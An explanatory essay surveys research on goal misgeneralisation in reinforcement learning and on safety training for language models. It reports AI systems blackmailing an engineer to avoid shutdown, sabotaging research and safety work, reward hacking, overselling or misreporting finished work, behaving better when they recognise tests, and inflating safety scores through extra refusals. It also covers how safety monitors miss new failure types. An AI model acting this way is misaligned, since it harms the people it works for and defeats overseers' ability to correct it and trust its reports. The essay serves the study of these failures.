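In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent starts at the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach it. The only reward is 10 for collecting the coin. An agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the end of the level will both run right and collect 10, so the reward cannot favour one goal over the other.

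In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the gaps, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. It is a simple case of what Christiano called a malign failure, although the agent can't cause any harm in CoinRun. Plaut's group later used the same game to test when an agent should ask for help.

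To distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence, researchers can compare two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is pursuing some goal, or it is following a fixed routine with no goal. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is low but the goal explanation fits better. In a small grid world, one agent went to where its target used to be, and its path was about eight million times as likely under the goal explanation as under the routine explanation. An agent that had memorised one route and then got lost fitted the routine explanation better. The calculation is impractical in complex environments, where researchers have to judge by watching the agent.

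Langosco and colleagues tested which wrong goal the CoinRun agent had learned by making the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. The agent had therefore learned to move right, not to reach the wall. The coin may have had some influence, because agents missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

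Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it, and more randomisation helped further. Rohin Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that scattering coins over just the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere.

Other games gave less encouraging results. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had given it no reason to prefer shape to colour, and developers who thought only about varying positions would have missed the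 ambiguity.

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation can occur only if the training environment is varied enough to make the agent competent in new situations and some unintended goal coincides with the intended one during training. More variety can therefore make matters worse if it does not separate the two goals. For example, training an agent on thousands of new layouts with the coin always at the end makes it better at reaching the end of a level while ignoring a coin placed elsewhere.

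### Choosing levels by regret

Developers who know that the coin's position matters can simply move it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method for developers who don't know which levels matter. It relies on regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible result in a level:

regret = (the highest expected reward any agent could earn in the level) − (the expected reward this agent earns there).

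In one game, a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. A level is "telling" if the cheese is somewhere else, so that going to the corner and going to the cheese lead to different results. If the cheese is worth 1, a corner-seeking mouse never finds it in telling levels, and 1% of training levels are telling, then the mouse's average regret is only 0.01. Real training never finds the perfect agent, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce the corner-seeking mouse. If training uses only telling levels, the mouse's average regret is 1, a hundred times as high.

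Minimax regret training lets an adversary choose the levels:

minimise, over θ, the largest expected regret that any mixture of levels can produce.

The adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse only levels where the cheese is not in the corner, producing a regret of 1. A mouse that always takes the best route to the cheese has a regret of zero in every level. Training that gets within 0.01 of this ideal therefore produces a mouse with a regret of at most 0.01 on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove general versions of both results. The first result is only that ordinary training can produce the wrong agent, not that it will. The second assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, though a weaker version covers agents that see only part of the level.

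Regret is a better guide than a low score because some levels are impossible. A mouse scores zero if walls surround the cheese, so an adversary that looked for low scores would fill training with impossible mazes. Training on the examples with the highest loss had the same problem with the unidentifiable picture of a cat or dog. Regret is zero in an impossible maze because no mouse could do better.

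In the simpler of the two practical methods, the adversary is a program that repeatedly draws levels at random, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a store of levels for the agent to train on. Suppose one level in 1,000 is telling and the store holds 1,000 levels. After drawing 100,000 levels, the program has found about 100 telling ones. If the agent has mastered the ordinary levels by then, the telling ones have the highest regret, so they all stay in the store and make up about 10% of it, compared with 0.1% of levels under random variation.

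That increase can change what the agent learns. Agents trained on randomly varied levels learned the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were telling in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method taught the right goal when 1% of levels were telling, and some did so with a smaller share. The best version randomly edited the stored levels and estimated regret using a program that solved each maze. The program calculated the highest possible expected reward exactly, so only the agent's own expected reward had to be estimated from its attempts. This method was robust in all three games at every share above zero that the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000.

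Most real tasks have no program that can calculate the best possible result. The researchers therefore also tried estimating the best possible score in a level from the highest score the agent had ever achieved there. This worked badly in a game where a mouse collects keys to open chests. In training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In telling levels, keys were plentiful and chests were scarce, and the mouse wasted time on keys it didn't need. With few chests to find, it rarely got a high score by luck, so the estimate understated its regret. The version that edited levels did worse than random variation when it used this estimate.

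A regret-based adversary also cannot amplify a level that it never finds. If training contains no levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, the method helps only if its edits can create some. Someone also has to score those levels correctly, which is easy when the goal is to reach cheese but much harder when a robot has to weigh breaking a vase against delivering coffee late. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, addresses cases where nobody can supply the scores. Its agent kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, without any information about rewards, and learned to go for the coin.

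### Whether good conduct generalises as well as competence

AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that an AI system's capabilities generalise better than its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the aims people intended. A system might then act competently in situations far from its training but no longer behave well.

One argument for this view starts from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions. The same rules of logic and physics help with almost every task, so a simple solution that works widely is likely to be a competent one. Even a badly designed task usually teaches some skill, since an agent that finds and exploits a scoring bug is still learning to solve problems. Good conduct lacks this general reinforcement because only human judgements reward it, and those contain mistakes. If the people rating a chatbot sometimes prefer flattery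 to honesty, the simplest rule that fits their ratings may be to tell them what they like to hear, and a chatbot that was always honest would score slightly lower.

Errors of skill also tend to become apparent. A programming agent that thinks every February has 28 days will eventually see a program fail, and it has a reason to fix the error because it wants the program to work. A chatbot that has learned to flatter has no comparable reason to stop, because it would judge its flattery by its existing aims, which may include pleasing people.

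In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that an AI system's good values will likely carry over to new situations better than its abilities. Millidge reasons that judging whether an outcome is good is usually much easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. For example, developers often train language models with a reward model that scores answers, and it can be a small addition to a much larger model. Similarly, children know what they want long before they can get it, and adults seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model learns a great deal about them from ordinary text. Millidge adds that when a system is unsure whether an outcome is good, it can assume the outcome is bad and usually do fine.

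CoinRun seems to support Soares, since the agent's skill carried over and its goal did not. The agent also learned to move right, which is a simpler rule than finding a coin, as the simplicity argument would predict. But skill did not carry over automatically in these games. Agents needed to train on up to 10,000 levels to cope with new ones, and they learned almost nothing general from a fixed sequence of levels. Goals were not always hard to teach either, since placing coins in the last fifth of a level was enough to make an agent look for coins everywhere. The clearer difference is that developers could detect a lack of skill by testing agents on new levels from the same generator, but could not detect a wrong goal that way.

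The robot hand could correct errors of skill because its sensors showed when the cube moved differently from what the network expected. A CoinRun agent that ran past a coin received no sign that it was doing anything wrong. Its parameters were also fixed during the test, so the experiment can't show whether an agent that kept learning would have corrected its goal.

Langosco and colleagues also found evidence against a broad version of Millidge's claim. Their training method used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward the agent would still receive from each position. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference, so the critic's estimates generalised no better than the agent's behaviour. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, however, because the critic learned only from CoinRun's rewards,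 and Millidge's argument depends on how much language models learn about human values from text.

A system can assume the worst when unsure only if it notices that it is unsure, and two of the detection methods that Plaut's group tried failed at this on CoinRun. The comparison with checking proofs also has a weakness, because a reward model may judge most answers well and still make a few bad mistakes. Millidge accepts the danger that an agent trained to maximise the model's score will find these mistakes, much as the adversaries found KataGo's weakness.

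The harder problem for Millidge's argument is that a system can understand what people value without acting on it. Millidge also recognises this gap, and says it is still not fully clear how to instil values in such systems. The coin has a close parallel in language models, because examples of good behaviour can fit more than one set of values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, for one model, the effect of such documents faded as the tests moved further from the training distribution.

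## Broader safety training for language models

A chatbot that behaves well in conversation may have learned to behave well everywhere, or only in conversation, and its training is consistent with both. The difference matters once people give the model software tools and let it work alone.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. Post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then turns it into an assistant or agent. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model's behaviour acceptable rather than to make the model more capable.

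### Training on the decisions people fear

In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Herd objects to training a model as a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour extends to running the world. Herd considers such decisions far from a chatbot's training data and proposes training on them directly. In one scenario, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy its own parameters out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realises that it could influence the people around it to run the world in ways almost everyone would prefer.

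Developers would also vary the context of each decision, including its length and irrelevant details, as Sadeghi and Levine varied the walls of their simulated corridors. A program would generate the scenarios, and many would probably be adversarial. Most training would still concern ordinary uses, so Herd thinks adding a small share of very different examples need not have major drawbacks. Herd presents this as a partial solution alongside other measures.

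Broader training requires someone to decide what the right answers are. An otherwise flawless model might notice that humans are a tiny fraction of the beings it could help or harm, and its training would determine its response only if developers had thought about such cases. One commenter asked why developers who could generate good actions for new situations wouldn't use that process to make the decisions. Herd replied that training is more efficient and builds the conclusions into the model's parameters, where they may be harder for a capable model to disregard than a prompt.

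Herd's main worry is that a strong reasoner might reject the training. Suppose developers train a system to seek power ruthlessly and to reason extremely well, then finish with examples in which it concludes that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. Herd expects such a system to decide that it had been mistaken about its goals. Real training is less extreme, but its aims of following instructions, keeping users engaged and solving hard problems can still conflict. If the rest of the training gives no strong arguments for other goals, Herd thinks the added examples could help a lot. The outcome is hard to predict because nobody has a clear idea of what a "true goal" would be in such a system.

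### What chat data left out

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this and how to stop it.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's misbehaviour in tests such as the blackmail scenario. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. They mostly blame the lack of coverage. The great majority of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat without tools, whereas in the blackmail scenario the model reads a company's emails and decides what to send. They think the model reverted to patterns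 learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acting as an AI in such a story might. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude, and much more often when it had another name. This suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude.

The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning. But that experiment used only training environments aimed at harmlessness, so it cannot show whether training in coding or other skills had contributed to the problem.

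The main measure was the average rate of misconduct in three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In these scenarios, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic pretrained the models in these experiments before it published the blackmail scenario, so the scenario could not have been in their pretraining data.

Training on scenarios much like the test reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Claude generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The researchers then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option, totalling about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

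The researchers then kept the same kind of scenario but improved the answers by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the text a model reads before a conversation, when generating them. The best instruction told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned to answer this way without it. In one new answer, an AI facing an unfair measure of its performance reasoned that changing the data would be falsification, and decided to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. The earlier answers had also refused to cheat, but with less discussion of ethics. Training on the new answers reduced misconduct to about 3%.

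### Giving advice instead of resisting temptation

Kutasov and colleagues also wanted training data that looked less like the test, so they generated conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks on both sides but says it should not choose the threshold, because that decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid.

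| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, AI resists and gives ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data matched the best near-test data with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. To find out why it worked, the researchers removed steps from the process that produced it. In the full process, Claude drafted a scenario, revised it and answered it. A new copy of Claude then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Skipping the step of revising the scenarios raised misconduct to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Skipping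 the step of rewriting the answers raised it to 19%, just below the original 22%.

Training on unfamiliar situations therefore did little by itself. The dilemmas were equally far from the test with or without the rewriting, and nearly all the benefit came from better answers. This limits what Herd's proposal can achieve by adding scenarios, because training on many different dilemmas with mediocre answers may hardly change a model's behaviour.

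The advice data was also closer to the test than its format suggests. The process of creating it started from a summary of the feared behaviour, an AI willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. In the dilemmas, users could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. The model did have to transfer a judgement about acceptable means from giving advice to taking action, but the experiment does not show that training a model to be kind in chat generally would prevent blackmail.

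In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed the context of reinforcement-learning environments but not the users' requests. In these environments, a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into complying. The researchers gave some of them definitions of software tools and longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present, but honeypot scores still improved faster when training included the altered environments. The researchers call the gain small but significant in their results section, though they say in their introduction that misconduct fell substantially.

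One plausible reason is that chat-only training lets a model treat the absence of tools as a sign that the safety rules apply. Adding unused tools breaks that link, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it cannot show how much the tools contributed.

### How training close to a test can hide a problem

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 kinds of situation, and developers have tests for only three of them. Failures on those tests suggest that there may be others. If the developers train on situations like the three they test, the model may pass every test and still misbehave in the other 97, leaving the developers without evidence of those failures. If they train on something quite different and the three failures disappear, there is better reason to think that many of the others have disappeared too.

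Kutasov and colleagues found signs of this problem. Training on near-test scenarios lowered misconduct in the honeypots but not in a broader automated assessment kept separate from training. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of that assessment. Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the near-test scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Those later models differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the near-test data.

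Training on data similar to a test still makes sense for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known trick, where the test covers most of the problem. But Kutasov and colleagues thought blackmail was a symptom of a much broader fault. They warn that their evidence is limited because they tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models, using Anthropic's own training system and evaluations, and that other companies may get different results.

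### Rewarding good conduct in 5% of the data

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested a broader version of the idea with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about serious harm and willingness to accept correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 subject areas, from medicine to creative writing, along with criteria for a good answer.

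In one conversation, a director is expecting an important visitor in 50 minutes and wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots. Changing the brightness means updating the robots' internal software while most of them are working. A good answer suggests a low-risk way to meet the request. If an update is necessary, the answer limits it to a few robots on their chargers, includes a plan to reverse the change and states the remaining risk.

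The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three regressions were statistically significant. The new model also matched or beat the comparison model on tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

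In a stricter test of transfer, all the added conversations were about health. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations of behaviour outside health, with 14 significant improvements and one significant regression. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best. A general measure of misalignment also improved, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. In the reverse experiment, the researchers left out all conversations about health and science, and the model still improved on health evaluations.

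When Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the chosen traits, results improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations. None improved significantly when they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. As with Anthropic's advice data, a wider range of situations was not enough without a good standard for the answers.

Some of the improvement came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Refusing may be right when a request is dangerous, but it can raise a safety score without improving the model's judgement. The researchers therefore compared answers to questions that neither model had refused. The new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

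That average overstates the transfer, because seven of the 20 evaluations measured traits the model had trained on. The average gain was about 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other 13. With refusals excluded, the score on a test of scheming (secretly pursuing unwanted aims) rose by only 0.002, and the score on a test of deception in the model's written reasoning fell by 0.003. Excluding refusals may understate the gains, since it removes every case in which refusing was the right response.

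How widely such training generalises depends partly on whether good conduct is one general trait or many separate ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations and found that models which did well on one tended to do slightly better on others, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. This is more than chance would produce, but far too weak to predict much about a model's score on one evaluation from its score on another. The researchers acknowledge that evaluations which look very different from the training data may still depend on the same underlying honesty. If so, the training data covered more of what the evaluations measured than its subjects alone would suggest.

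### The same transfer in the harmful direction

Bad conduct can also spread, so that a model trained to misbehave in one narrow area starts misbehaving in unrelated ones, for example by giving harmful advice or deceiving people. Betley and colleagues (2025) called this emergent misalignment after fine-tuning language models to write insecure code. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from Betley and colleagues' dataset, in which a user wants help with an app that records car repairs and the assistant supplies code with a serious security flaw and no warning.

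The usual explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of character because it was trained on text by and about many kinds of people. A careless or malicious character would be more likely to write insecure code, so training on that code may strengthen the character, including its other habits. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite evidence from the internal activity of such models. Wang and colleagues found patterns associated with toxic characters, and strengthening those patterns increased misconduct in a wide range of tasks. Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice weakened patterns associated with a helpful assistant, and that restoring them improved behaviour.

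The same explanation would account for the health experiment. Rewards for careful, honest medical answers could strengthen a careful, honest character in the model, which would also make it less likely to cheat on a programming task. But the explanation also implies that developers cannot treat safety training as separate from everything else a model learns. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave models information about reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) and then trained them on tasks that allowed it. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began trying to sabotage safety work. This is close to the conflict Herd feared, although no one has shown that the models reasoned deliberately about goals. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

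Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether good conduct survives later harmful training by fine-tuning two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had already gone through reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, and the other had had no reinforcement learning. Both became much worse at answering health questions, with scores on the main health evaluation falling by 0.31 and 0.35. On a set of questions about alignment, the score of the model with trait training fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other. The researchers acknowledge that any long course of reinforcement learning might have protected the model in a similar way.

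The researchers tested a milder form of pressure by prompting the models to act as a medical assistant that gives misleading guidance. The average score across five health evaluations fell from 0.455 to about 0.336 for the model with trait training and from 0.395 to 0.144 for the comparison model. Both models in this test had the same amount of reinforcement learning, so the added data probably explains the difference. Both responded about equally well to a prompt that encouraged careful medical answers, so the model with trait training had not simply become harder to influence.

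### Where more varied data did not help

Developers also use monitors, which are separate models that read conversations and flag unsafe ones. Feng and colleagues tested whether more varied training data helps monitors recognise new kinds of failure. Existing monitors were trained on so many unsafe conversations that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They set each monitor to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. One based on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, caught 91% of familiar unsafe conversations but an average of 31% across the seven new kinds.

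They then added some of the missing failures to the training data and tested monitors on the others. Some of the failures resemble each other, so examples of an assistant lying about a failed tool, for instance, help a monitor notice an assistant using tools secretly. A simple before-and-after comparison would not have separated this effect from a benefit of variety. For each test, the researchers therefore trained six monitors, each with one other kind of failure added, and counted the conversations that at least one of them caught. They compared this count with that of a single monitor trained on all six kinds. If monitors learn something general from variety, the single monitor should catch more.

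| New kind of failure | Caught by the original monitor | Caught by at least one of six monitors | Caught by one monitor trained on all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming in written reasoning | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Secret use of tools | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safety training | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
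| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Advice that manipulates the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Variety clearly helped with scheming and secret tool use, but made little difference or seemed to do slight harm elsewhere. The gains from variety may be larger than the table suggests, because each of the six monitors could flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they could raise up to six times as many false alarms as the single monitor. Variety helped with scheming on all six underlying models tested, but helped with secret tool use on only four. No monitor trained on the other six failures caught much more than 10% of the insecure code.

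Training monitors to recognise many other kinds of misconduct hardly helped them recognise insecure code. Spotting a security flaw takes technical knowledge that examples of flattery and manipulation do not supply. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training a model to write insecure code can change its behaviour in many other areas. The monitors only classified conversations, so the experiment is indirect evidence about how the monitored models would behave.

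Feng and colleagues got more consistent results by combining monitors with detectors of unfamiliar inputs. The best combination for the Gemma monitor raised the average share of unsafe conversations caught, across both familiar and unfamiliar ones, from 38.8% to 45.7%. It also flagged 98% of harmless Swahili conversations, because the training data contained no Swahili. When the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the training data of a similar combination, its false alarm rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and it caught as many unsafe conversations as before. A few examples can therefore greatly reduce false alarms on a new kind of harmless input, but someone must first check that the input is harmless.

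Safety training can also improve without adding new situations to the training data. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained three small language models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They presented the pairs roughly from easy to hard and, between stages, updated the model used as a reference point. Compared with standard training on the same pairs, this cut harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts by an average of 13.6 percentage points. They first had to clean the data, because in one widely used collection 82.2% of the answers marked as preferable were unsafe. The labels only indicated which of two answers was safer. More data of that kind would have taught a model to give unsafe answers in more situations.

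Li, Sovrano and colleagues found in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) that changing a request's form but not its meaning often reduces models' safety much more than their usefulness. This supports Soares's claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment, at least for this kind of shift. Rewarding good conduct in more subject areas would not necessarily prevent this loss of safety, because the subject of the request stays the same.

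### Models that recognise tests

All the experiments on models' conduct assume that a model behaves in a test much as it would in use. Language models can often tell when someone is testing them, and they may act differently when they do. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests, misbehaves at a rate *a* when it recognises one and at a rate *b* when it does not. Then

measured misconduct = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

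If *a* is 0 and *b* is 20%, raising *r* from 10% to 90% cuts measured misconduct from 18% to 2% without improving the model's behaviour outside recognised tests.

Alexa Pan, citing Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, notes that the model was much more likely than Claude Sonnet 4 to mention in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. She thinks this made it appear better behaved. A commenter on Herd's essay said that Anthropic had apparently tried what Herd proposed with this model, and that it had increased the model's awareness of tests. Herd agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired and called this bad news for alignment. Herd suspected that the model learned to classify the examples as tests because they were too few and too similar in form, and thought that more varied contexts should help.

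Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less, and in some cases misbehaved more. Recognising tests therefore accounted for some of its apparent improvement over earlier Claude models, but with those representations suppressed it was still at least as well aligned as they were. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also reports that removing awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it.

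Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high rate of recognition therefore does not by itself show that a score is wrong. Researchers also cannot rely on what models say about being tested. OpenAI warns that models' thinking about oversight may stop appearing in their written reasoning as training continues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use in at least some layers.

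The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has realised that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. Either way, the problem already affects decisions about real models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

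This problem is most serious for training on near-test scenarios, which could teach a model to recognise honeypots. Anthropic's advice data is less likely to do that, because the AI in those conversations faces no temptation itself. However, the final test still used honeypots, and better ethical reasoning might include noticing that a situation looks contrived. The monitor study largely avoids the problem, because its monitors classified finished conversations and had no behaviour of their own to adjust.

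Jagadeesh and colleagues made the most direct check of whether the gains from trait training depend on the model recognising tests. Sixteen of their 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's models, which should look much less like a test. The model with trait training did better on 14 of the 16, so its improvement was not confined to artificial prompts. But its average gain on these 16 was 3.6 percentage points, against about 11.5 on the other 37. Part of that difference could arise because the model recognised tests, or because the two sets measured different things. Real conversations also include few of the high-stakes decisions that Herd wants to train on, so they offer little evidence about those.

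Ordinary failures may be easier to check, because users can see some of them without designing a test to provoke them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, from its author's experience, that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks. More serious misconduct still appears in tests. In another study, Anthropic found transcripts of models secretly sabotaging AI research that they objected to, including one in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training process.

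Models may also mistake real situations for tests. One commenter on Herd's essay asked whether a model in use would sometimes do this because unusual situations look fake to it. Herd believed that Gemini 3 often made this mistake. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might then behave well in the rare, important decisions that people worry about most, but Herd did not want to count on that. The same model might also decide that nothing it did was real.

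## Documents about how an AI should behave, added before post-training

In situations that safety training barely covers, a model may revert to behaviour learned in pretraining, as Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 did in the blackmail scenario. Several groups have therefore tried to change that behaviour by training models on articles and stories about AIs that behave well, before the models learn to act as assistants. Other language models wrote most of these texts.

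Adding these documents is usually called alignment midtraining, because it tends to happen between pretraining and post-training. The documents look like ordinary web text, and the model learns from them as it does in pretraining.

### Why documents might change behaviour

Suppose the examples in post-training fit two sets of values, A and B. If training weighed the two as a statistician would, then

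odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the examples under A ÷ their probability under B).

When A and B predict the examples equally well, as the two goals in CoinRun did, the fraction is 1 and the outcome depends only on the earlier odds. The documents are meant to raise the earlier odds of the intended values. Real networks do not follow this formula exactly, but it helps explain several of the results below.

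Kutasov and colleagues use Claude to generate the documents. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as podcast transcripts, and splits each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for doubting AI progress. It drafts several documents for each subtype, and a new copy of Claude rewrites them. The researchers instruct Claude not to invent facts about Anthropic's constitution and to include some documents that criticise it. Any words attributed to Claude must fit the constitution, because the model might otherwise learn misconduct from them.

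When the researchers trained models on the same material rewritten as chat answers, the models recalled the constitution less well and made up more about it. The researchers suspect this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas chat answers on a new subject may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

### Pretraining on good and bad AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on ordinary data with most text about AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

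Each of the test's 4,174 questions posed a dilemma with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving a developer. For 2,671 of these questions, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbook material and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
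|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and most of the benefit remained after post-training. It also lowered scores on standard tests of ability by two to four percentage points. Developers can add the documents late in training. When the researchers put 500 million tokens of them into the last 1% of training, the model made misaligned choices 15% of the time after post-training, close to the 13% when they added documents throughout.

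After post-training, the model trained on the bad documents throughout chose better than the ordinary model. But when the bad documents came only near the end of training, the rate after post-training was about 45%, ten points worse than the ordinary model's.

The drop from 45% to 9% comes from a narrow test. Picking one of two listed actions is much easier than noticing a dilemma while doing a job, and even the questions without matching documents concerned the same kinds of danger. OLMo 3 7B, a public model of similar size that the researchers had not altered, made misaligned choices 15% of the time, so more extensive ordinary training may achieve about as much as adding the documents.

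Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the characters a kind AI companion. Fiction helped far less than the documents about high-stakes decisions. The researchers suggest that those documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test, but also that fiction may have helped less because most of a novel's text is plot and scenery.

### Stories and a constitution for Claude

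Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction. They took a base model, which had not yet been through post-training, and trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution. They then trained it on a general set of chat examples. Misconduct fell significantly, even though the stories did not concern blackmail or the other tests.

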